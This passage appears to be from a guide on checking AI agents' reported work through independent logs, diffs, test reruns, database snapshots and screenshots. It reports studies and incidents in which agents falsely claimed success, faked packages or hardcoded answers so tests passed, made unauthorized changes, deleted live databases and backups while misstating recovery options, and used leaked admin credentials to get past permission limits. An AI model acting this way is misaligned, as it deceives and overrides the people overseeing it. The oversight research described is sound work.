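likelihood ratio = P(record | done) / P(record | not done)

A ratio of 1 means the record is equally likely either way, so it isn't evidence for either possibility. To use the ratio, an overseer converts the starting probability to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

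The figures in this example are invented. Before seeing any evidence, the shop's owner thinks there is a 0.70 chance that the agent changed the coffee price in the database, which gives odds of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. The agent reports success 98 percent of the time when it has made such a change and 75 percent of the time when it has not, perhaps because it seldom notices its failures. A fresh export that the owner runs from the database shows the new price 98 percent of the time when the agent made the change and 2 percent of the time when the agent did not, for instance because another program had made the same change.

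| Record | Likelihood ratio if the record shows success | Chance the work was done | Chance if the record does not show success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 0.98/0.75 = 1.31 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| The independent export | 0.98/0.02 = 49 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The report raises the owner's confidence from 0.70 to only 0.75, while the export raises it to 0.99. Both are equally likely to show success when the agent did the work, so the difference comes entirely from how often each would show success when the agent didn't. Forgeability and honest mistakes by the agent both make such false successes more likely.

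The last column shows why reports are still worth reading. If an agent that usually reports success didn't do so here, the owner's confidence would fall to 0.16. Auditors treat what a company's managers tell them in much the same way. Under the standard IAASA publishes, asking people questions may uncover a misstatement, but their answers alone ordinarily cannot show that there is none.

An owner can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the agent makes the same claim in its report, a progress file, a summary, a spreadsheet and an email. If the agent wrongly believes it changed the price, it will probably write the same thing in all five places, so the last four add almost nothing and the probability should stay near 0.75. An owner who multiplied by 1.31 for each of the five would instead reach 0.90. An owner may multiply the ratios of two records only if an error in one would not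 make the same error in the other more likely.

Records with different writers can also fail this test. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues made a failed test appear as a pass both to the model and in the harness's record. Their outside log of messages to and from the model contained the same false result, because it recorded what the model had received. A separate log of the computer's processes contained the test program's exit code, which indicates whether a program succeeded. That log exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

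In the same study, Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked readers whether a given record had been tampered with. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the untouched ones, a ratio of about 10. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85 percent of the altered records but also 42 percent of the untouched ones, a ratio of about 2. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37 and 10 percent, a ratio of just under 4. The alterations were deliberately subtle, so cruder ones would probably be easier to spot.

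Comparing the record with an outside log worked much better. On 84 new runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, a program found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 untouched records. It did report omissions in 15 of the untouched records, but these were real calls that SWE-agent had dropped. The runs were all coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the result depends on the harness being unable to write to the log. Dai and colleagues ensured this by making the logger each run's only route to the network. Because they could have rewritten the log themselves, they also obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the log exactly.

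### How far the auditors' ranking applies

Auditors were ranking evidence by its source long before there were AI agents to check. IAASA's standard gives five generalizations. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from an independent source outside the company. Evidence from inside is more reliable when the company has effective controls over how people prepare and keep it. What the auditor observes directly is more reliable than what they infer or are told, documents are more reliable than spoken statements, and originals more reliable than copies. According to the standard, all of these have important exceptions, and an independent source may be unreliable if it lacks knowledge of the subject. The mail service in the shop's job, for example, is independent of the agent but has no information about whether the prices in the emails are right.

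The ranking is under revision. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026), which writes the international standard, proposed a new version in August and opened it to public comment. New Zealand's standard setter, the External Reporting Board (XRB), summarizes the changes in *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026). Auditors now only have to consider the reliability of information, but under the proposal they would have to evaluate it, looking at attributes such as accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Listing completeness and authenticity separately suits agents' logs, because a hash chain helps establish authenticity but not completeness.

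The first and third generalizations carry over well to agents, but the preference for documents does not. In a company, minutes written during a meeting are harder to adjust than someone's later memory of it. An agent reports nearly everything in writing, and it can produce detailed minutes afterwards in seconds. The preference for originals also needs adapting, because a digital copy can be identical to its source. The owner should care more about whether the supplier's price list passed through the agent than about whether it is a copy.

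The comparison is weakest on internal controls. Companies make their records more reliable by dividing work, so that one employee makes a payment and another approves it. Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent often records its own approvals. If the shop's agent works under the owner's login, it can change the prices, export the table and file the export among the shop's records. An auditor would class that export as an internal document, and the owner should give it no more weight than the agent's report.

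## Edits to files and code: diffs and repeated tests

Edits to code are among the easiest of an agent's actions to check, because programmers already keep earlier versions of their code. Most of them use Git, which stores a project as a series of commits. Each commit is a saved version of every file that Git tracks. An overseer who records the hash that identifies the current commit before the job starts can later compare every tracked file with its earlier version.

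### What a diff proves

A diff program finds what changed by looking for the longest sequence of lines that appears in both the old and new versions in the same order. It treats those lines as unchanged, and marks the other old lines as removed and the other new lines as added. If the old version has m lines, the new one has n, and they share a sequence of L lines, the diff contains m − L removals and n − L additions.

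In the shop's job, the pricing script contains a function that takes a product and the supplier's listed price and returns the price to store. The old function returned the listed price for every product. The agent added a rule for products on discount:

```
 def new_price(product, listed):
-    return listed
+    if product.discount > 0:
+        return product.price
+    return round(listed, 2)
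```

The old function has two lines and the new one has four. They share only the first line, so the diff shows one removal and three additions.

The diff proves exactly how the text changed. It doesn't show that anyone ran the new code or that the code works. If the shop's product records had no field called "discount", the script would crash at the new second line, but the diff would look the same.

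A diff also covers only what the program compared. Git's plain "diff" command compares the working files with the staging area, where Git collects changes for the next commit. It therefore omits any edit the agent has already staged or committed, and any new file that Git isn't tracking yet. An agent could show the owner an empty diff after rewriting the whole script. The harness should instead compare the final files with the commit noted before the job, and list untracked files separately. The diff doesn't cover installed packages, server settings or the product database, so these need their own snapshots.

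### Running the tests again

A test runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected one. After the diff, the next evidence to ask for is a test that the harness runs itself, on the exact version in the diff, in a clean environment that it sets up. The agent then cannot misreport the result or edit the code after the test, and nothing left over from its work can help the test pass.

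*Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that records the command, its exit code, a hash of the full output and the number of tests that ran. The tool also keeps failed runs. An agent can make a set of tests pass by deleting the one that fails, so Assay blocks a change if fewer tests ran than before, unless a person has approved it. An agent could still weaken a test without deleting it, so the overseer should also look for changed tests in the diff.

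Sometimes the test program crashes before it reaches the test. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) counts such a run as unknown rather than as a pass or a failure. Gao studied 118 attempts by agents to repair bugs in open-source Python projects. In one attempt, an agent edited a function in Django, a framework for building websites, and used a name that the file never imported. The test program called that function while starting up, so it crashed before either of the two requested tests began. The agent still reported a fix. When Gao let the test program start with the original function and restored the agent's version before the tests began, both tests ran and failed.

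A test can also pass without showing that the change works. Suppose the shop's agent tests its new function on the coffee and gets 8.80, which the old function would also have returned. A better test uses a tea on discount at 6.00 that the supplier now lists at 6.60. The old function returns 6.60 and fails, while the new one returns 6.00 and passes.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often agents rely on tests that pass even without the repair. They recorded the checks an agent ran after its first edit in 643 attempts to fix 110 bugs. They then reran each check on the original buggy program, keeping the agent's changes to the tests but not its changes to the program. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare this way, 46.0 percent also passed on the buggy program. Such checks can show that a repair broke nothing else, but not that it fixed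 the bug. When the agent worked without extra feedback, 23.8 percent of its attempts ended in a submitted repair that had no stronger passing check than these to support it.

An overseer can copy this method with little delay, since the replays took a median of 11 seconds per attempt. When Xu and Wu told the agent the result of each replay, the rate fell from 23.8 percent to 13.6 percent. A general reminder to think about what the test covered lowered it only to 21.4 percent. The share of bugs actually fixed stayed at about 66 percent throughout, so the feedback improved the evidence but not the repairs. In a smaller trial with a second model, giving the agent the replay results had no detectable benefit beyond that of the reminder.

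Even a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code can fail to check what the user asked for. Programs often hold text back to send in batches, and "flushing" sends it at once. In another Django bug that Gao studied, a command to flush did nothing. One agent left the command broken and made the program flush after every write instead. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text, and then checked only whether any flush had happened, so the automatic flushes made it pass. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and then gave the command, the repair failed. It also crashed on some outputs that had worked before. Another agent's correct repair got the same official test results, but its diff put the flush in the right function.

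### When the agent checks its own work

Agents seldom skip testing altogether. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined four coding agents and had access to the tool calls of two, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Those two ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps. The study still confirmed 13 overclaims across the four agents.

The weakness is what the agents' checks miss. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) had ten models attempt each of 89 command-line tasks three times. Language-model judges read each run, found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, and recorded the results of its next checks. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and graded the solution with the official tests.

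Agents checked 99.53 percent of the solutions they completed. The table gives the other main results for the ten-model average and for two models that differ sharply.

| Measure | Average | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete solutions that were correct | 31.93% | 49.24% | 12.02% |
| Wrong solutions that the agent's check exposed | 61.43% | 49.60% | 69.75% |
| Solutions passing the agent's check that were correct | 51.52% | 64.21% | 29.75% |
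| Exposed errors that the agent then repaired | 49.36% | 75.46% | 23.65% |

On average, a solution that passed the agent's own check was about as likely to be wrong as right. Correct solutions passed 90.25 percent of the time and wrong ones about 39 percent, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.3. The ratio was about 1.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.1 for the much smaller Qwen model, so GPT-5.5's checks were weaker evidence, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to find. GPT-5.5's solutions that passed were correct more often only because more of its solutions were correct to begin with.

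An agent's report that a check found an error deserves more trust than its report of success, because when a check exposed an error, the solution was wrong 92.65 percent of the time. These figures depend partly on the judges, who matched human labels 77 to 87 percent of the time on a sample of only 20 runs. All ten models ran in the same harness, and newer models may do better.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents' final reports were less reliable when they claimed completion. The researchers asked coding agents to build new agents or improve existing ones, then compared the coding agents' reports with their recorded actions, the files they delivered and the feedback they had received. The records contradicted six of 42 reports on newly built agents and three of 19 on agents tuned to score higher. All nine were among the 40 reports that claimed completion,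 while the other 21 admitted partial completion or failure. The researchers didn't count a report as false just because the work later failed tests that the coding agent had never seen.

At the end of development, eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases that the coding agents could see, but they averaged only 9.9 on unseen cases. One coding agent had written the answers to its two example cases into the program. An overseer should therefore keep some tests where the agent cannot read them.

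### Tests that pass with an invented package

Most software depends on packages that other people have written. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested what agents do when they cannot get one. Matter built small projects that each needed an unobtainable package, such as one on a company server that the agent could not reach, and asked agents to set up the projects so that their tests could run. The right response was to report that this was impossible. If the tests passed, the agent had invented the package or changed the tests.

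Matter first used two existing setup systems, Repo2Run and SetupX. Their agents usually wrote a fake version of a missing package, and both systems mostly recorded a success. Repo2Run's check confirms only that the test program can find the tests; it doesn't run them. In one set of SetupX runs, the agent faked the package in all 16 runs that had no rule against doing so, and in 15 of the 24 that had one. Some agents mentioned the rule and then broke it. One wrote that it must not imitate the missing package, then called writing a fake one "the expected environment setup".

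Matter then built a simpler agent and ran it with two models, 16 times per model in each condition. Without countermeasures, both models cheated every time. Giving them a tool for reporting problems made no difference because neither used it. Neither model cheated when the instructions explicitly forbade replacement packages and the model could end the run by reporting a problem with the tool.

The same measures needed adapting to work with other agents. SetupX's agent stopped cheating only when reporting a problem became a tool call like any other action. Repo2Run's agent still cheated in 13 of 16 runs after that change. It stopped when Matter also replaced the prompt and removed a repeated reminder to pass the tests. These trials used only two impossible projects, so they are weak evidence of how often agents invent packages in ordinary work.

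They do show why the overseer needs a clean environment. Matter tested each project in the state the agent had left it, fake package included, because a pass was the sign of cheating. An overseer who tests the agent's finished environment will see the same pass and may take it for success. If the harness installs packages from approved sources, a fake one that the agent installed elsewhere will be missing and the tests won't start, so the result will correctly be unknown. If the agent put the fake package among the project's own files, the diff or the list of untracked files will show it.

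### From tested code to running software

A tested script doesn't change what customers see until it runs on the shop's server. Someone has to build it (assemble the code and its packages into a form the server can run) and then deploy it (put that build into service). The evidence should follow the same order, since there is no point in checking the server for a version that failed its tests.

| Evidence, in order | What it settles for the shop | What could still be wrong |
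|---|---|---|
| Diff from the starting commit | Which lines of the script changed | The script may not run |
| The harness's test run on that version | The tested products get the right price | Products nobody tested |
| Build record | The build came from the tested version | The server may not have received it |
| Identity of the running software | The server is using that build | It may be failing |
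| Health check | The server responds to requests | It may respond with wrong prices |
| Product page opened as a customer would | The page shows the right price for that product | Other products and pages |

None of these can replace another. The server could pass a health check while running last month's script. The coffee isn't on discount, so its page could show 8.80 even if the rule for discounted products failed.

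*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product and uses agents to plan, write, review and release its code. Its deployment system once accepted a request before the running software had changed. The acceptance showed only that the system had received the request, so an agent that took it as proof of deployment would have reported a release that customers didn't yet have. MewDesign now requires evidence of which version is running and whether it is healthy. For one release, the agents confirmed that the running software matched the approved version and hadn't restarted, searched its logs for serious errors and ran two tests of the whole service.

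### Evidence that expires when the code changes

A good test result can come from a different version of the code than the one the agent delivered. In *AgentSWE*, four of the six contradicted reports on newly built agents claimed that code worked or had passed checks, though the coding agent had never run the final version. In one, the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. Another coding agent, working on a tuning task, delivered its third revision but described features from its fourth.

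Pang and colleagues deal with this by tying every piece of evidence to a version. Their evidence record has six fields: the claim, the artifact it concerns, the version, the verifier, the result and the time. For the shop, a record might contain the claim "discounted products keep their price", the pricing script, the hash of the commit, the harness's test run, "pass" and 17:40 on 2 November.

A rule then determines when a job may close. Let Q be the set of claims the job requires, E the evidence collected and H the current version:

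close ⇒ for every q in Q there is an e in E with e.claim = q, e.version = H and e.result = pass

Every required claim needs a passing result for the current version. If the agent changes one line of the script at 17:45, H changes and the 17:40 result no longer counts. Similarly, each human approval covers one action on one version and can be used once.

Pang and colleagues describe a release that the rule stopped. At 14:16, the workflow recorded that an approved version was running correctly in the test environment. At 14:59, a review led to a new commit, which voided the approval, the test results and the lock that had reserved the old version for release. The system opened a replacement request at 15:01. When the reviewing agent looked at it 55 minutes later, the passing test results were for an earlier state of the branch the change was meant to merge into, so the agent stopped instead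 of reusing them.

That is one episode at one company, MewDesign, where all the researchers work. The system's main designer also collected and analyzed the data. The researchers examined 50 records created over less than three days. Five changes reached the test release stage, of which three went ahead and two stopped. They did not compare the system with another way of working, and outsiders cannot inspect the original records. The system also has a known gap, because the code can change after an agent checks the version but before it acts.

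The rule is justified even without this episode, because a test result from the old version would be the same whether or not the new version works. Programmers already apply the idea to each other's work. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes settings that cancel an approval when the code beneath a proposed change is updated. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends canceling approvals after new commits because someone could otherwise get harmless code approved and then add something dangerous just before the merge. *Relic* (2026) reports that a team of agents learned much the same rule, under which test results expire when the main branch changes.

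Rerunning every test after every edit can take a lot of time. Assay, a method from Tiwari and colleagues, reduces the number of reruns by hashing each part of a project together with everything it imports, directly or indirectly. If the shop's pricing script imports a rounding function, a change to that function voids the script's test results, but a change to the email template does not. On five public projects, agents using Assay had to recheck between 7.9 and 81.9 percent of claims. Tying each claim only to its own part of the code would have missed 23 to 68 percent of the needed rechecks. Assay follows imports only between a project's own files, so it would not detect a renamed "discount" field in the product database. A shop with one short script can rerun all its tests after each edit.

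## Changes to databases and settings: snapshots before and after

An overseer needs a snapshot from before the job and another from after it to see what an agent changed in a database or on a settings page. A product database usually shows only current values, whereas Git keeps every committed version of the shop's pricing script.

### How to compare two snapshots

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the scope, meaning the tables, columns and settings that the comparison will cover. For the shop, this should be the whole product table and not just the prices on the supplier's list, because the agent can change anything in that table.
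2. Save everything in the scope before the agent starts.
3. Save it again after the agent stops, using the same export program.
4. List every difference. A program matches the rows by their key, an identifier such as a product number that stays the same when other values change. It then lists the rows that appeared, the rows that disappeared and the rows whose values differ.
5. Compare that list with the changes the job requires and permits, which the overseer wrote down beforehand.

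*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses this procedure to grade agents on 224 office tasks in replicas of four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Each task lists the expected changes and the fields to ignore, such as a record's last-update time, which the software changes automatically. An agent fails the task if anything else changes, even if it did everything the user asked for.

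In symbols, let D be the set of differences found, R the changes the job requires, and P the changes it permits, which include all of R. The work passes if

R ⊆ D ⊆ P

If a required change is missing, R is not contained in D. If the agent changed something without permission, D is not contained in P. A wrong value violates both parts of the rule, because the required change is missing and the agent made an unpermitted one instead.

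### Three errors in the shop's prices

Suppose the product table has 400 rows. The supplier's list covers 120 of them, and two of those are on discount, so 118 prices should change and two should not. The other 280 rows should also stay as they were. The agent reports that it updated 118 prices. The snapshots agree with the owner's instruction except in three rows, shown here with the coffee for comparison:

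| Product | Price before | Correct price after | Actual price after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 8.00 | 8.80 | 8.80 | Correct |
| Green tea | 5.00 | 5.50 | 5.00 | Missing change |
| Cocoa | 4.00 | 4.40 | 44.00 | Wrong value |
| Mint tea, on discount | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.60 | Unrequested change |

Exactly 118 prices differ between the snapshots, as the agent reported, because the missing change and the unrequested one cancel out in the count.

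Now suppose the owner checks the final prices of the 118 products that should have changed. That check finds the errors in the green tea and the cocoa but misses the mint tea, which isn't one of the 118. If the agent then corrects the first two, every price on the owner's checklist will be right, but the shop will still be overcharging for mint tea. Checking the prices of all 120 listed products would catch that error, but it would miss that the agent had set an unlisted biscuit's stock count to zero. The owner therefore needs to compare the whole table.

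The same check works for settings. Turning on the new prices should change one setting on the shop's website. If the settings exported before and after differ in two places, something else has changed too.

An overseer can't count on the agent to check the state. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, gave 15 models tasks in which the first attempt to change something returned an unclear status. Each model did every task twice, once where the change had taken effect and once where it hadn't. In 235 of the 310 runs that reached this point, the agent neither looked up the relevant state nor retried successfully. Agents completed 67 of 180 runs when the change had taken effect, about as many as when the status was clear, but only 14 of 180 when the change hadn't taken effect. Comparing snapshots would have shown whether it had, whatever the status message was.

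### How often the end state contradicts the report

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measured how often false success occurs. Advani collected 9,876 public records of agents from eight model families handling simulated customer-service requests. The requests came from tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the final state with the one each task requires. The agents failed in 1,730 runs.

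Advani then sorted the failures with a program that searched the agent's closing message for set phrases. If the message claimed that an action, such as a refund, was complete, the run counted as a false success. If the agent admitted that it couldn't do the task or handed it to a person, the run counted as an honest failure. A human reader agreed with the program on 91.5 percent of a sample of 200.

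False successes made up 45 percent of the failures in airline tasks and 48 percent in retail tasks, but only 3 percent in telecom tasks. The three types of task produced 616 false successes in total, or about 6 percent of all runs. Their share of failures also varied by model, from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state. Agents may make fewer false claims when a second party can check them, and Advani treats this as a hypothesis to test in more settings. The 3 percent comes from just 15 cases in one domain, and telecom tasks also differ from the others in ways that could explain it, such as the kind of problem the customer brings.

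The second part of the study used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in shopping, payment and other personal apps. Agents record their own verdict of success or failure in a database, and separate tests check the final state. Two of the four agent designs never recorded a failure, so Advani used only the other two. Those two recorded a verdict in 1,879 of their failed runs, and 75.8 percent of those verdicts were success. An overseer reading a report of success also needs to know how often such reports are wrong. The two designs recorded success 2,014 times, and the tests contradicted 1,425 of those verdicts, or about 71 percent.

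The AppWorld agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and even the tau2-bench models are no longer the newest. The study is good evidence that false success can be common, but current agents may have quite different rates.

Advani also tested whether language models could spot false successes by reading the record of a run. The test used AUROC, here the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Five judge models, each tried with five sets of instructions, scored at most 0.64 on tau2-bench, even with the full task specification. None of them saw the final database. They rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes, so confident closing messages seem to have misled them.

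The best judge scored only 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weaker evidence against judges because the test compared false successes with honest failures, so the agent had failed in every run. Even a perfect judge, asked whether the task was complete, would answer no each time and could score 0.5.

A simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in a run did better on tau2-bench, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. A person who reviewed the 10 percent of runs it rated most suspicious would catch 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms, and the score fell below 0.70 when the classifier moved between airline and retail tasks. Such a classifier can help an overseer choose which runs to inspect first, but comparing the state directly gives better evidence about any one run.

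### Changes nobody asked for

Many checks test only for the result the user wanted. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on business software. Its checkers confirmed that the requested state existed at the end, but not that everything else was unchanged, so an agent that created the right record twice would pass. The researchers later searched the recorded requests for changes nobody had asked for. On tasks that asked only for information, one agent had changed something in 9 of 465 cases and another in 2 of 466.

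*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) set out to measure such changes, using 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. Each task has a goal and a separate list of changes the user authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, which also has an internal ticket. An agent that replies and then comments on the ticket meets the goal but exceeds the request.

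Across 2,211 runs with 11 models, 12.8 percent of the runs that met the goal also included an unauthorized change. Much of that came from 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The agent was supposed to ask first, so any change it made counted as unauthorized. The goal counted as met whatever the agent did. Without those tasks, the figure was 4.1 percent. Success rates were a poor guide to which models made unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88 percent of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9 percent of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent.

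These figures measure whether changes were permitted, not whether they were harmful. A comment on the ticket might be welcome even if it wasn't permitted. The shop's owner also has to decide which changes to permit. If the owner is happy for the agent to correct spelling mistakes in product names, the list of permitted changes should include that.

The benchmark found unauthorized changes by examining successful tool calls, which works when the tools are the agent's only way to change anything and their effects are fully known. In a live database, a command can alter rows it doesn't mention. For example, deleting a supplier may automatically delete that supplier's products. Snapshots that cover both the supplier and product tables will show the lost products even if the trace contains only the command to delete the supplier.

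### Keeping the first copy out of the agent's reach

The overseer should have the harness take the first snapshot before the agent starts, because a later copy may already contain the agent's changes. The harness must also store the snapshot where the agent can't write to it. Otherwise, an agent that raised the mint tea's price from 6.00 to 6.60 without being asked could make the same change in the snapshot, and the comparison would show no difference.

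An agent can also destroy the data that the earlier copy describes. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from Replit, a coding platform, had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, and held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved version, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

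A snapshot taken after the deletion could have shown that the records were gone, but only an earlier copy could show what they had contained. The recovery also proved that the agent's statement about the rollback was wrong, which Lemkin could not have learned from the agent.

A backup is little help if the same command can delete it. A coding agent at the startup PocketOS deleted the storage volume that held the live database in April 2026. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on that volume too, so they were also deleted. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) report in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that the hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups. They also describe an incident at DataTalks.Club, where an agent deleted a live database and its automatic snapshots, and the data was recovered from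 a copy that Amazon's support staff held. In both of these cases and the Replit case, the data survived somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

Kaya and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments. They ran small models 9,468 times on a simulated shop, across nine database systems, and measured damage in the databases themselves. In 215 of the 392 runs that permanently lost protected data, the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table, stored beside the original. Recklessness doesn't fully explain these losses, because one task told the agents to remove everything except the tables on a list, and the list left out the backup. In at least a fifth of all the runs that caused damage, the agent left no usable account of it, usually because it reached its turn limit before writing a report.

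Limiting the agent's permissions helps protect the copy, but agents sometimes get around the limit. In 24 of 4,032 runs with restricted permissions, the agent read and used an administrator's login details that the researchers had left in one of the shop's tables. The harness should therefore store the first snapshot under a separate account whose password isn't anywhere the agent can read.

### Other people's changes, other places and private data

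While the shop's agent works, customers keep buying things and a colleague may correct a price. The before-and-after comparison will list those changes along with the agent's. Pysklo and colleagues avoid this by giving every run its own copy of the environment, so all the differences come from the agent.

A business can do something similar with a branch, a temporary copy of a database that shares unchanged data with the original and stores only what changes. *Introducing Consort* (2026) describes a coding system that runs every check on a fresh branch of real data and then discards the branch. The shop's agent could make its price changes on a branch, and the owner would compare the branch with its starting state before applying the changes to the live database. Applying them needs its own comparison, because the live prices may have changed in the meantime.

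If the agent has to work on the live database, the owner can give it a login that nobody else uses. The database's change log can then show which differences between the snapshots came from that login. If the log doesn't account for a difference, its source is unknown, and the owner shouldn't attribute it to the agent or to a colleague.

Timing can also make correct work look wrong. Sahu and Arora (2026) argue in *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* that business data changes continuously, so an answer is right only relative to the data that existed when someone asked. They criticize tests that grade agents against one final snapshot. If a colleague put the coffee on discount at 17:30, after the agent had raised its price, the 18:00 snapshot would show a discounted product with a new price. The owner's claim allows for this because it exempts only products that were on discount when the job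 began, and the first snapshot records which products those were.

A before-and-after comparison shows only changes within its scope. Changing a price might also make the shop's software email every customer who follows that product, and those emails would not appear in the product table. Before the job, the owner should find out what the software does automatically when a price changes, then widen the comparison or ask for other records.

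Widening the scope can create a privacy problem. A snapshot of the customer table is another copy of names and addresses, which someone could steal or keep for too long. The owner can leave out tables that the agent has no permission to change. For the rest, the export program can replace each private value with a keyed hash, which is a hash calculated with a secret key. The comparison will then show that an address changed without showing the address. An ordinary hash is too weak for something like a phone number, because anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match. However, nobody can restore a lost address from its keyed hash or use the hash to see whether a new address is right. *Introducing Consort* instead has each branch inherit the original database's rules on who may see data and which values to mask.

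### What matching end states hide

Two snapshots show the state at only two moments. If the agent set the coffee's price to 0.88 by mistake and corrected it ten minutes later, the snapshots would look the same as if it had entered 8.80 the first time, even though customers might have bought coffee at the wrong price. The snapshots also can't show whether the agent got an approval that the owner required before the change.

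Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for problems in runs that had reached the right result. They tested three models on airline and retail tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. For each run that the benchmark counted as a success, GPT-5 then judged whether the agent followed the company's policy, described that policy correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes, depending on the model and domain, failed at least one check, and Cao and colleagues call these runs "corrupt successes".

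Excluding corrupt successes changed the ranking of the models. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 68 to 16 percent and Kimi-K2-Thinking's fell from 61 to 27 percent, which put Kimi ahead of Mistral. GPT-5 stayed first but fell from 79 to 58 percent.

The range of 27 to 78 percent includes other violations besides forbidden actions. Cao and colleagues examined 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks by hand, and actions that broke policy made up between 24 and 35 percent of the violations, depending on the model. Many of the others were false statements to the customer, such as an invented rule or a wrong refund amount. The checks also give a minor misstatement the same weight as a forbidden refund. The researchers confirmed about 94 percent or more of the flagged cases for each model, but they didn't look for violations that the judge had missed. The judge was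 GPT-5, which evaluated its own runs as well as those of competing models.

Snapshots would reveal few of these violations, because a false statement to a customer doesn't change the database. An overseer needs the conversation and the trace to find them, which is why some verifiers check the trace as well as the state.

A check of the end state can also make an agent look worse than it was. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) compared a check of the final result with a fuller one that also covered how the agent handled permission and unclear requests. In six completed runs, the agent needed an answer from the requester, but no trusted answer was available. All six runs failed the check of the final result, but one failed the fuller check, which left the other five undecided. In the shop's job, the green tea's price could have stayed unchanged for a similar reason. The supplier's list might have shown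 two prices for it, and the agent might have stopped to ask the owner which was right.

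## Actions on a screen: screenshots and follow-up checks

Some of an agent's work leaves no file or database that the overseer can read. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), by Huawei's openJiuwen team, points out that much software has no interface for other programs, so an agent has to look at the screen and click as a person would. In the shop's job, the agent turned on the new prices with a switch on the website's admin page. If the website's host lets the owner view that page but not export its settings or read a log of changes, a screenshot may be the closest thing the owner has to a record of the setting.

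The harness should take that picture, and take another after every action. In the openJiuwen team's harness, each successful click or keystroke returns a new image of the window, and the agent can't choose whether the image is captured. An image that the agent attaches to its report deserves no more trust than the report. Even the harness's image shows only what the agent brought onto the screen. If the agent had opened a test copy of the website, the image would be genuine but show the wrong switch.

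### What one image leaves out

A screenshot shows what was on display at one moment. In an example from *StateAct* (2026), a spreadsheet shows the same total whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number. If someone later changes the figures above that cell, only the formula will give a new total. Other rows may also be hidden or off the screen.

Unsaved work can look finished too. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that types the right formula but closes the spreadsheet without saving it, and another that edits a picture but never exports it. Both runs look correct in every frame, so even a complete set of screenshots wouldn't expose the failure. A single image also can't show what came before or after it. The shop's switch might have been on before the agent started, or a colleague might have turned it off a minute later.

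In *Interactive Reward Agent*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 321 desktop tasks by the evidence needed to judge them. The visible screen was typically enough for only 40. Another 89 depended on settings the screen didn't show, and 192 on a file the agent had to produce. The researchers favored tasks with scattered evidence, so screenshots may be enough for a larger share of ordinary tasks.

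Their own verifier turns each instruction into a list of conditions and queries the machine about each one. It agreed with the tasks' test scripts 86.9 percent of the time. But it passes a task when more than 80 percent of the conditions hold, so a task with six conditions can pass with one unmet. An owner who cares about every condition should require all of them to hold.

### Pairing an action with what followed

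*SmartSnap*, the December 2025 paper with the example of the agent that returned to the home page, has the agent gather evidence for its own work. The researchers rejected the agent's statement that it had finished as evidence, because an agent rewarded for success has a reason to leave out failures. They also rejected the final screenshot, because it may show an irrelevant page and because some tasks can be judged only by comparing the screen before and after an action.

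Instead, *SmartSnap* defines a piece of evidence, called an exhibit, as the pair

(aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

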